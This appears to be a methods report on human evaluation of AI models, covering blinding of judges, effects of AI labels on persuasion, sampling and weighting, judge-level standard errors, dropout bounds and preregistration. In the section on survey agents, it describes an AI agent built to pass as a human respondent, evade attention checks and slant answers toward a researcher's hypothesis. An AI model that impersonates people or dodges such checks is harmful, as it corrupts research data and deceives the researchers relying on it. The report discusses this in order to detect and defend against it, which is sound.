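Working with several companies may reduce an evaluator's dependence on each of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise, so no single company could have ended METR's access to the other three. This would not help if all four disliked the same conclusion, such as a recommendation to slow down.

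A second evaluator would provide a more direct check. A government could choose a team with no prospect of future work with the developer, give it the same confidential files and have it reach a verdict before seeing METR's. The developer would have to trust more people with its secrets, and a single disagreement could come from differences in skill rather than ties to the developer. But if the two teams repeatedly judged the same evidence, and the one that depended on the developer for access was consistently more lenient, the gap would begin to measure affiliation bias.

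## Hiding the source of an argument from its judges

An engineer can't favour her employer's model over a rival's if she doesn't know which model wrote which answer. Hiding this information from judges, called blinding, is cheaper than recruiting matched outsiders and also guards against loyalties that nobody thought to ask about. But judges can often work out the source anyway.

### What researchers can hide

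Researchers can hide four facts, each of which can bias a verdict in its own way.

| Hidden fact | Bias that hiding it removes | What can give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a human or an AI wrote the text | Prejudice for or against machines | Length, speed, stock phrases |
| Which developer's model wrote it | Loyalty to an employer, or a brand's reputation | A familiar style, or a model that names itself |
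| Which experimental condition applies | Leniency towards the new method | The format, such as a second debater |
| Which result the researchers expect | A wish to please them | The wording of instructions and questions |

Few studies hide all four facts from judges: which model wrote an argument, whether AI wrote it, what format the experiment uses, and what result the researchers expect. Arena conceals which models wrote the answers until people have voted, but voters know that both answers came from AI models. Judges in a debate experiment can see whether they are hearing one adviser or two, so researchers can't hide the format, though they can avoid mentioning that they expect debate to win. Anthropic's staff survey did not hide the model's name or the answer Anthropic expected.

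Blinding removes only the influence of the fact it hides. Someone who thinks vaccines don't work will still think so when the argument for them is anonymous, and someone who can't follow a proof won't understand it any better when its author is hidden. Blinding also doesn't change the tastes that judges share. Belluzzo and colleagues hid the debaters' identities, but this didn't change how much the raters valued clarity and formality, on which the AI did well. An engineer used to her employer's terse model may still prefer terse answers when the models' names are hidden.

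### What blinding changes in clinical trials

The best measurements of the effect of blinding come from medicine. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which two sets of assessors judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. One set knew which patients had received the experimental treatment and the other did not.

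They compared the odds ratios from the two sets. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment fails divided by the number whose treatment succeeds, and the odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's. A lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 0.64 times the blinded assessors', which exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36%. For example, if treatment fails for half of the control patients and blinded assessors find an odds ratio of 0.5, the failure rate among treated patients is 33%. With the average bias, unblinded assessors would report an odds ratio of 0.32, or a failure rate of 24%.

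It took few errors to produce this bias. The two sets of assessors agreed about a median of 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on a median of 3% would have removed the difference between their results. So few errors can matter because favouritism shifts verdicts in one direction, while ordinary disagreements go both ways and mostly cancel out. Preference tests are just as sensitive to a small bias. If loyalty reverses a net 3% of verdicts, a model wins with 52% of the votes instead of losing with 49%. An employee can therefore agree with outsiders about most answers and still be biased enough to change the result.

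The bias is probably real, but it may well be smaller than the 36% average. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.64 is wide, running from 0.43 to 0.96. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials, 83 trials in all, and found a ratio of 0.86. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (2020) found no average difference between blinded trials and separate, unblinded ones, though it still recommended blinding as a safeguard. That comparison is weaker because trials that blind their assessors may differ in other ways.

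Most judgments of AI are subjective, and blinding seems to matter more for subjective outcomes. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a ratio of 0.55 for outcomes that depended heavily on the assessor's opinion and 0.93 for those that depended on it less, although this difference could be due to chance. For ratings on a scale, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports an exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations.

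Persuasion studies have no separate assessor, because the people who hear the argument report their own opinions. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, patients' own reports exaggerated the benefits of treatment by 0.56 standard deviations when they knew which treatment they had received. But patients usually hope that a treatment will work, and people who talk to a chatbot about tax policy have no comparable hope.

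Hróbjartsson's team also blinded some of its own members, giving the reviewers who rated each outcome's subjectivity copies of the trial reports with the relevant results blanked out. AI researchers could take the same precaution by deciding which judges to exclude for careless work before seeing how those judges voted.

### What happens when readers see an AI label

Experiments that vary the label on a text measure the bias that blinding would remove. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a short message about one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest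 nothing about the author.

Readers moved towards the message's position by 9.4 points out of 100 with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with no label. None of the differences was significant, but the AI label could still have reduced the shift by up to 2.9 points compared with the human label, more than a quarter of the persuasive effect. When the researchers left out people who had doubted their label, the estimated reduction rose to 1.8 points and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). Older readers responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

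Labeling a text as AI-written has more clearly lowered ratings of its quality. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) ran 16 experiments in which 27,491 people evaluated creative writing. People gave lower ratings when they believed an AI had written a text or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's business school. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) found a similar penalty for argumentative essays. But *Know Your Author* (Todasco, 2026) found no average effect on 254 readers' ratings of very short stories, although the readers thought the stories labeled as human-written had taken far longer to write.

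*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) measured the same people's views of both a news article and the policy it discussed, a universal basic income. The 3,861 participants were British adults drawn from a random sample of addresses. Half of them saw a note at the end of the article stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for the policy.

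One reason for the difference is that people rating the quality of writing are partly judging its author. Readers may count effort or sincerity as part of what makes a story good, and Raj and colleagues found that people rated AI writing lower because it seemed less authentic. But the merits of paying college athletes don't depend on whether a machine argued for it. Wang and colleagues add that support for a policy probably rests on settled political views, which a label on one article can hardly change.

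The effect on persuasion may also be too small to detect. If a message moves opinion by 10 points and a label makes readers discount it by 6%, the label reduces the shift by 0.6 points. Gallegos and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a difference of 3 points. The penalty found in ratings could therefore carry over to persuasion in full without showing up in any of these studies.

An AI label may make a message seem less accurate to people who know little about AI, but not to regular users. Gallegos and colleagues also asked how accurate the message was, and their AI label made no significant difference to the answers. About four fifths of their paid volunteers had used a chatbot, whereas around half of the British readers had heard little or nothing about generative AI. When Wang and colleagues first explained the technology to a random half of their readers, the label's effect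 on perceived accuracy shrank from roughly 0.24 points to 0.08. The two labels also differed, since the American one described the AI as an expert.

### How judges find out

In the 2026 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and they disabled pasting so that human persuaders couldn't use a chatbot's text. But participants could still have guessed. The AI's messages were more than five times as long as the elite debaters' and arrived almost instantly, while a debater writing at their usual pace would have taken more than eight minutes to produce a message that long. Participants also waited longer to be matched with a human than with an AI.

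The researchers never asked participants to guess whether their partner was human, because most participants had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. They did ask how human the partner seemed. This rating rose by 7.5 points out of 100 when they restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, so length and speed had probably helped reveal the AI.

This failure of blinding probably did not cause the AI's lead over human persuaders. If people discount arguments they think come from a machine, recognising the AI would have made it less persuasive. Recognising it could have made it more persuasive to people who trust machines more than strangers, and experiments with labels on short messages can't rule this out for a 14-minute conversation.

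Judges can also recognise AI from the writing alone, but this ability varies widely. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of many experiments, concludes that people on average can't reliably tell AI content from human content, and that they do worse with text than with images or voices. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read articles and say whether a human or an AI had written them. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles, but they also labelled about 52% of the human articles as AI. The five frequent users caught 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled only about 3% of the human ones.

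The five frequent users then judged more articles, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or made to sound more human. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300. They noticed words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", along with formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. Five people are a small sample, and the researchers had recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of an early participant who did exceptionally well. One of the five missed every article in the hardest set. The models were from 2024, and text from newer ones may have different telltale features.

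Even so, insiders are likely to be the hardest judges to blind because they read AI text all day. An employee may recognise her own company's model. Russell's experiment didn't test this, but one frequent user who had never tried Claude identified 97% of GPT-4o's articles as AI-written and only 80% of Claude's. Three others with no experience of Claude had no such trouble. Removing the models' names may therefore do little to hide the source from a developer's own staff. Having another model paraphrase every answer might not help either, since paraphrasing did not fool the frequent users, and it would change the writing that the judges are supposed to compare.

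### Checking whether blinding worked

Researchers can ask judges to guess the source and then calculate Bang's blinding index, a measure from clinical trials. For one group of judges, it is

(correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all judges.

If 60 of 100 judges guess correctly, 25 guess wrongly and 15 are unsure, the index is (60 − 25)/100 = 0.35. It would be 1 if everyone guessed correctly and about 0 if everyone guessed at random. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 31% of the readers who saw no label correctly guessed that an AI had written the message, and 39% thought a human had. The index is −0.08, so these readers showed no sign of recognising AI text.

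The index has to be calculated separately for each source, to distinguish an ability to detect AI articles from a tendency to answer "AI". The freelancers who seldom used AI score 0.13 on the AI articles but about −0.04 on the human ones, so their slight success on the AI articles mostly reflects that tendency. The frequent users score 0.85 on the AI articles and above 0.9 on the human ones.

A judge's guess can also depend on how much they liked the text. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after accounting for differences between people and between pictures. The same pattern appeared in an experiment with poems. Judges may therefore take an AI's answers for human work because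 they are well written, which would make the index overstate how well blinding worked. They may also guess "AI" because they dislike a badly written answer, which would make blinding seem to have failed.

It helps to ask judges for their reasons. A judge who mentions an instant reply has noticed a clue, but one who says the text had no soul may just have disliked it. The question should come after the judge's last verdict so that it can't influence any of the verdicts.

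Researchers can avoid relying on guesses by randomising the labels. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) did this with relationship advice, so readers could see AI advice labelled as human, human advice labelled as AI, or either with a neutral label. They rated the AI's advice higher whatever the label. However, 31% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may have paid little attention to the label. This design separates the effect of the writing from the effect of readers' beliefs about its author, but researchers must deceive participants and explain afterwards. They can avoid the deception by telling a random half of participants the true source and giving the other half no information about it.

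### Matching length and speed

Researchers can remove the most obvious clues by making the AI write like a person. This was harder than it sounds for Hackenburg and colleagues, because the models kept missing the word limits in their instructions. The researchers therefore changed the limit every day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the AI's average so far and p the share of the planned conversations already collected, the next target was

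(E − pM) ÷ (1 − p).

For example, suppose the target average was 51 words and the AI had averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations. The target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words. The AI ultimately averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message, close to the debaters' averages. Only the averages matched, so individual messages could still be suspiciously long. The AI also kept its own vocabulary.

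Unlike hiding a name, matching also changes the text. Cutting a reply to a fifth of its length removes arguments along with the clue to its source. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker out of 100 and reported learning less by a similar margin. The lost content, rather than better blinding, therefore probably explains why the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Researchers could test this by delaying the AI's full-length replies for one group and shortening its replies without a delay for another.

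Matching length and speed therefore suits a test of argument quality, but a study of a real product should leave both unchanged, even though more judges will then recognise the AI. If researchers can run only the unmatched version, they can at least measure how many judges recognised the AI and test whether telling people the source changes the result.

### When judges should know the source

People who open a chatbot know they are talking to a machine, and a supervisor watching two AI systems debate would also know that the arguments come from machines. If this knowledge makes them more trusting or more suspicious, a blinded test will misrepresent how they behave. But a covert influence campaign hides its use of AI, so a study of how well such campaigns work should also hide the use of AI from its participants.

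The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content. Gallegos and colleagues point out that comparing AI-labeled messages with unlabeled ones is the best way to predict the effect of such a law, because human writing would normally carry no label. Comparing an AI label with a human label is a better test of prejudice against machines.

The same reasoning applies to brands. A company that wants to forecast which of two assistants customers will buy should show them the assistants' names, since they will see the names when they shop. If it wants to know which assistant gives better answers, it should hide the names. In either case, the company has little reason to show the names to its own employees, who have a stake in the result that customers don't share.

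If researchers are unsure whether knowing the source matters, they can reveal it to a random half of the judges and compare the two halves. This takes a large study. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,500 people, divided among three labels, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points. A study with a hundred judges can't measure this effect, so its judges should have the same information as the people they are meant to represent.

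## Drawing a sample of judges and stating its uncertainty

Hiding the source of an argument makes a judge's verdict fairer, but the judge may still be atypical. If researchers recruit 200 volunteers and randomly assign half to read debates and half to read a single adviser, they can estimate how much debate helps those 200 people. Whether debate would help nurses or voters as much depends on how the 200 came to be in the study.

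### What each kind of sample supports

| Sample | Who gets in | What researchers can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | People drawn by lot from a list of the target population | Results for the population, with a known margin of error, if few people refuse |
| Quota sample | Volunteers, until each group (such as women over 60) is full | Results for the population, if the volunteers in each group resemble the rest of that group |
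| Opt-in panel | Anyone who signed up for paid studies and chose this one | Results for such people, and for others only with further assumptions |
| Self-selected visitors | Anyone who turns up | What the people who turned up think |

A random sample tends to match the population on every trait, including ones the researchers didn't consider, such as patience, whereas a quota sample matches it only on the traits they chose. But many people refuse to join a random sample, and those who accept may be unusually patient, so even a random sample usually needs some correction.

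Opt-in samples can produce very inaccurate results. In December 2023, a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls that result almost certainly wrong. A few months later, a random-sample survey by the Pew Research Center found that very few young people denied the Holocaust, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*.

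Part of the problem is that some people answer without reading, to collect a reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a Pew survey of 11,114 American adults from opt-in sources. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of four trap questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. Removing these people reduced the share who said yes to at least ten of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%. That drop was to be expected, because the trap questions and this measure both catch people who say yes to everything. But the share of irrelevant or nonsensical written answers also fell, from 12% to 7%.

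A stricter method, matching people to a national voter file, backfired. It discarded 64% of the sample and raised the share of yes-sayers to 12%. Most of the people who had refused to give their names and addresses were apparently genuine.

Careless respondents distort some studies more than others. In a preference test that shows the answers in random order, someone who clicks without reading picks each model half the time. If 18% of judges do this and the rest prefer model A 60% of the time, A's win rate is 0.82 × 60% + 0.18 × 50% ≈ 58%, so A still wins. But suppose a survey asks people whether a chatbot has ever talked them out of taking a medicine. If the true figure is 1% and a tenth of respondents say yes to everything, about 11% of answers will be yes.

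### Weighting a pool to match a population

Researchers can correct a lopsided pool by giving some judges more weight than others. Suppose 1,000 people each compare models A and B once, and 800 of them are technical workers. The technical workers prefer A 70% of the time and the others 50%, so A's win rate in the pool is

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66%.

If technical workers make up only 10% of the target population, the estimate for the population is

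0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 50 = 52%.

In effect, each technical worker now counts as an eighth of a judge and each of the others as four and a half. The estimate therefore rests mostly on 200 people. If w is a judge's weight, the weighted pool is about as informative as a random sample of

(sum of all w)² / (sum of all w²)

people, which here is 246. The margin of error grows from 3 points either way to 6, so the study can no longer tell which model the population prefers. A researcher who knew the target population beforehand would have done better to recruit fewer technical workers.

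Weighting can't correct for a group with no members in the pool. Suppose a tenth of the population is over 75 and nobody over 75 took part. If A's win rate among everyone else is 52%, its true overall win rate could be anywhere from 47%, if the over-75s all prefer B, to 57%, if they all prefer A. Filling the gap with AI-simulated respondents is risky because they tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

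Weighting also cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. Suppose that two thirds of the non-technical judges use chatbots every week and prefer A 60% of the time, while the rest prefer A 30% of the time. Together they give the 50% in the example. But if only a third of non-technical people in the population use chatbots weekly, the true rate for non-technical people is 40%, and A's overall win rate is 43%. A researcher who weighted by occupation alone would report 52% and wrongly conclude that the population prefers A.

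Paid panels may well have this problem. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, about 63% of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. In an earlier British sample drawn from random addresses, around half had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Some of the gap reflects the different dates and questions, but researchers who study reactions to AI should at least ask their judges how often they use it.

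Weighting can also magnify the effect of careless respondents. In the survey that Mercer describes, trap questions flagged people who claimed to be Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than white respondents. Mercer thinks many had lied about being Hispanic. A researcher who has too few Hispanic respondents and counts each one twice also doubles the weight of anyone who lied.

### Five judges or a hundred

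In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out that researchers treated the people in their experiments as a sample but forgot that the words were a sample too. A finding could hold for the 20 nouns in an experiment without holding for nouns in general. Researchers who evaluate AI can easily make the opposite mistake, by collecting thousands of questions but assuming that any other judges would have given the same ratings as the handful they used.

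Suppose that judges rate a model's answers from 0 to 100. Some judges are harsher than others, so their personal averages have a standard deviation of 10. Each judge's ratings also vary around that judge's own average, with a standard deviation of 20. If J judges give N ratings in total, shared equally between them, and the answers don't differ in quality, the standard error of the overall average is

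√(10²/J + 20²/N).

With 100 ratings from 5 judges, the standard error is √(100/5 + 400/100) = 4.9 points. With 100 ratings from 100 judges, it is √(100/100 + 400/100) = 2.2 points. Collecting 10,000 ratings from the same five judges would reduce it only to 4.5 points, because differences in harshness would still be averaged over only five people.

A researcher who treats the five judges' 100 ratings as independent will report a standard error of about 2.2, as if 100 people had given them. The correct margin of error is about 14 points either way, compared with 4 for the hundred judges. It is larger than the standard error of 4.9 suggests because the researcher has only five people from whom to estimate how much judges differ.

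Harshness matters less when every judge rates the same two models, because a harsh judge marks both down and the difference between them stays the same. Judges still differ in taste, however. If one likes short answers and another likes long ones, replacing the first with the second changes which model wins. For a comparison, the 10 in the formula should therefore be the standard deviation of the judges' average preferences, not of their harshness.

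Questions add a third source of error. If the model's average rating varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15, the formula gains the term 15²/I, where I is the number of questions.

| Judges | Questions | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

Statisticians call the effects of judges and questions crossed random effects when each judge rates many questions and several judges rate each question. In *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (2008), Baayen, Davidson and Bates showed how to estimate both at once. Such a model treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the judge, an adjustment for the question, and a residual.

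Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar model for their persuasion experiments, with one adjustment for each persuader and another for each person persuaded. But they treated the ten policy issues as fixed, so their margins of error strictly apply only to those ten, which the elite debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them best. AI's lead over the human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the issues, which suggests a standard deviation between issues of at most about 2 points. Treating the issues as a random draw would widen the margin of error on AI's 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters from 1.5 points to a little over 2, so the lead would still be clear.

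Adding AI judges is a poor substitute for recruiting more people. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that a panel of 32 models reproduced the spread of human answers only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would, because the models shared errors.

### AI agents that take surveys

These formulas assume that the judges are people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online surveys. It takes on a persona with a set age, education and income, remembers its earlier answers, and types letter by letter with occasional typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When asked for the capitals of American states, it got 95.5% right as a person with a postgraduate degree and 30% as someone who had not finished high school. It could also infer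 the researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. A few such agents among the judges could make debate look useful even if it isn't.

Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, but not that many agents are doing so. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) mainly objects that giving an agent a survey link is much easier than keeping it on a panel for months, where the platform checks identities and compares behaviour across studies. One of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is fair because Westwood had not tested his agent inside a panel.

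Two studies have since measured the problem. The first, funded by Prolific, found signs of AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and in around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Westwood told Retraction Watch, in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that nobody outside Prolific could verify this because the company had not shared its detection tool.

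The second study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), is by university researchers and is easier to check because its data and materials are public. The researchers gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that humans rarely failed but AI agents often failed. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five. The failure rate online was 6% on Prolific, 41% on Mechanical Turk and between 8% and 20% on the other five platforms.

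Not every failure came from an agent, since a person who pastes in text from elsewhere can also fail. On average, respondents from Mechanical Turk rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the suspect responses.

An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that passed the four it attempted. The agent cost $6.23 per survey to run and the survey paid $1, so it would have lost money. But at the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid their debate judges, the 22.5 minutes it took would earn about $13, although those researchers used a platform that recruits by referral. Agents will probably also get cheaper.

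Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk permanently on 30 September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. The findings about agents on Mechanical Turk are no reason to doubt the reading experiments that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, because those experiments predate ChatGPT.

Platforms have responded with identity checks and software that looks for non-human behaviour. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* also advertises double researchers' money back for any agent that its checks miss. But under the terms on the same page, researchers get the credit when the checks flag a submission, so the guarantee doesn't protect them from an agent that goes undetected. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing AI-text detectors did little better than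 chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent, though clues in the agents' behaviour helped.

### Judges who ask a chatbot

A real person may also ask a chatbot for the answer. Sehgal and colleagues measured this by matching 408 workers' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they used it for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Five percent of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. Researchers had decided whether to pay for 60 assisted submissions where the instructions clearly banned AI, and they paid for all 60.

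The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services, or lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly. Other estimates are much higher. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people and found rates from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though that doesn't prove they used a chatbot.

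The 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies of all kinds, and judging a debate may tempt people to use AI more than most tasks do. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers used AI more on studies that took longer and paid more. A debate takes a while to read, and a bonus for the right verdict gives judges a reason to paste the debate into a chatbot.

This could create a false result if judges do it more in one format than in another. Suppose that unaided judges are right 60% of the time after either a debate or a consultancy, and that a chatbot would be right 90% of the time. If 20% of judges consult it about the longer debates and 5% about the consultancies, accuracy will be 66% after debate and 61.5% after consultancy. Debate will appear to raise accuracy by 4.5 percentage points even though it has no effect.

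Researchers can easily tell judges not to use AI and disable copy and paste. Xu and Malkin found that measures like these reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data, perhaps because people who stop using a chatbot still don't read carefully. For an important result, researchers could have a random subset of judges work in person and check whether their verdicts differ from those of the judges at home.

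### Repeat participants and dropouts

Some people take part more than once. *The detection and management of attempted fraud during an online randomised trial* describes an open online experiment that rewarded participants with vouchers. Three email addresses, apparently belonging to one person, accounted for 268 of 831 voucher requests. In the formula for judge variance, one person who answers 268 times counts as one judge. Panels that verify identities make repeat participation harder, but the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that people have bought and sold Mechanical Turk accounts on Facebook.

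Other people leave before the end, which is a serious problem if more of them leave one condition than another. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to read debates and 1,000 to read consultancies. Because the debates are longer, only 800 people finish them, and 600 of these (75%) give the right verdict. Of the 900 who finish the consultancies, 600 (67%) are right. Debate seems to raise accuracy by 8 points, but the extra 100 people who gave up on debates may have been careless readers who would have been wrong anyway.

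David Lee's *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009) proposes a way to calculate how much difference this could make. The method assumes that everyone who would finish a debate, the longer format, would also finish a consultancy. The consultancy group then contains about 100 extra people who would have quit if assigned a debate. The researcher doesn't know who they are, but can remove 100 people in the two most extreme ways.

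- If all 100 were wrong, 600 of the remaining 800 were right. That is 75%, so debate made no difference.
- If all 100 were right, 500 of the remaining 800 were right. That is 62.5%, so debate helped by 12.5 points.

The effect of debate on people who would finish either format is therefore between 0 and 12.5 points. These limits, called Lee bounds, don't include sampling error, so the full range of uncertainty is wider.

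If debates might also keep some people who would have quit a consultancy, the assumption fails. The researcher can then only calculate the extremes by supposing that the missing people were all right or all wrong, so the effect among everyone assigned could be anywhere from −10 to +20 points. It is much better to prevent uneven dropout, for example by making the two formats take equally long. Researchers should also apply attention checks before assigning people to a condition, because excluding people afterwards can create the same imbalance as dropout.

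### Fixing the plan and keeping the records

Researchers make many choices that can change a result, such as which judges to exclude and how to count ties. In a preregistration, they publish these choices before they collect or analyse the data. Jha tried five ways of handling split verdicts in the same preference data. Four left the order of the six models unchanged, and the fifth changed the rank of four of them. A researcher who chose a method after seeing the results could have reported either finding.

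He had also committed in advance to reporting a stable ranking if he found one, rather than adding models until one changed place. When one of his AI judges narrowly failed a test he had set, he repeated the test with twice as much data, and the judge passed. He reported both attempts, which readers need to know about because testing halfway through and again at the end raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 8%.

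Preregistration doesn't make a sample representative. Researchers who preregister can still learn from patterns they did not expect; they only have to say which analyses they planned.

Readers also need to know who the judges were. Gehrmann and colleagues checked 66 papers on machine-written text against 29 recommended practices and found that the papers followed them 27% of the time on average. They blame poor documentation for how rarely others can replicate the results of human evaluations. Their audit dates from 2022, and reporting may have improved since.

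The Human Evaluation Datasheet, by Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz, is a standard form for these details. It covers how many judges there were, how the researchers recruited and trained them, and whether they were experts or were paid. It also covers whether the researchers already knew the judges and whether any judge was an author, so a completed form would disclose many of the ties that can cause affiliation bias. For online judges, it would help to add the platform and the dates, since a panel's quality can change within months. The number of people should be reported separately from the number of responses. The 2025 *Science* study of political persuasion needed a correction to clarify this distinction.

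Jha recommends publishing each judge's individual labels, which some preference datasets discard. If a dataset includes these labels and an anonymous code for each judge, rather than only an average over all judges, other researchers can calculate how much judges differ and correct a standard error that ignored those differences. If it also records each judge's occupation or age, they can reweight the results for another population, though detailed records may make judges identifiable.

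### A few experts or a large crowd

Experts cost more than laypeople and are harder to find. Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour and random laypeople £12, although that was for persuading people rather than judging. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, collected answers from about 500 Prolific users, paid the equivalent of about $12 an hour, but from only 48 lawyers and judges.

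A small expert panel can still be the better choice when the crowd shares an error. In the earlier example, 100 ratings from five judges had a standard error of 4.9 points, and 100 ratings from a hundred judges had one of 2.2. Suppose the five are unbiased experts, while the hundred are laypeople who miss factual mistakes and so overrate the model by b points on average. The crowd's typical error is then

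√(b² + 2.2²).

This exceeds 4.9 when b is more than about 4.4 points. If the crowd overrates the model by 8 points, its typical error is 8.3, and adding more laypeople could not bring that below 8. If the crowd overrates the model by only 2 points, its typical error is 3.0, and the crowd is both better and cheaper. The panel of five is therefore better for checking medical answers that laypeople can't evaluate, and the crowd is better for learning which answers patients prefer.

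Cost also affects how many ratings each judge should give. Suppose that recruiting and training a judge costs as much as r ratings. For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when each judge gives

√(r × 20²/10²) = 2√r

ratings, if the standard deviations are the same as before and the questions don't differ. A crowdworker who costs about as much to recruit as one rating should give two. A specialist who costs as much as 100 ratings to recruit and train should give 20. Long sessions with a few experts can therefore be a sensible use of money, provided that the standard error reflects the number of experts.

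Low fees can be misleading too. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) estimates that a respondent who meets a high quality threshold costs $8.26 on panels that recruit their own members and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other panels' members. Bradley runs Prolific, which sells access to the first kind of panel, so researchers should check his estimates with a small pilot on each platform.

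Researchers can also combine the two groups, for example by having a crowd rate 2,000 answers and experts rate a random 100 of them. If the crowd's average is 70 overall, and the experts rate the shared answers 6 points lower than the crowd does, the corrected estimate is 64. This method uses the experts to measure the crowd's bias while covering far more answers than the experts could rate alone. With only five experts, however, the 6-point correction is uncertain by several points, so any extra money is probably better spent on a sixth expert than on more laypeople.
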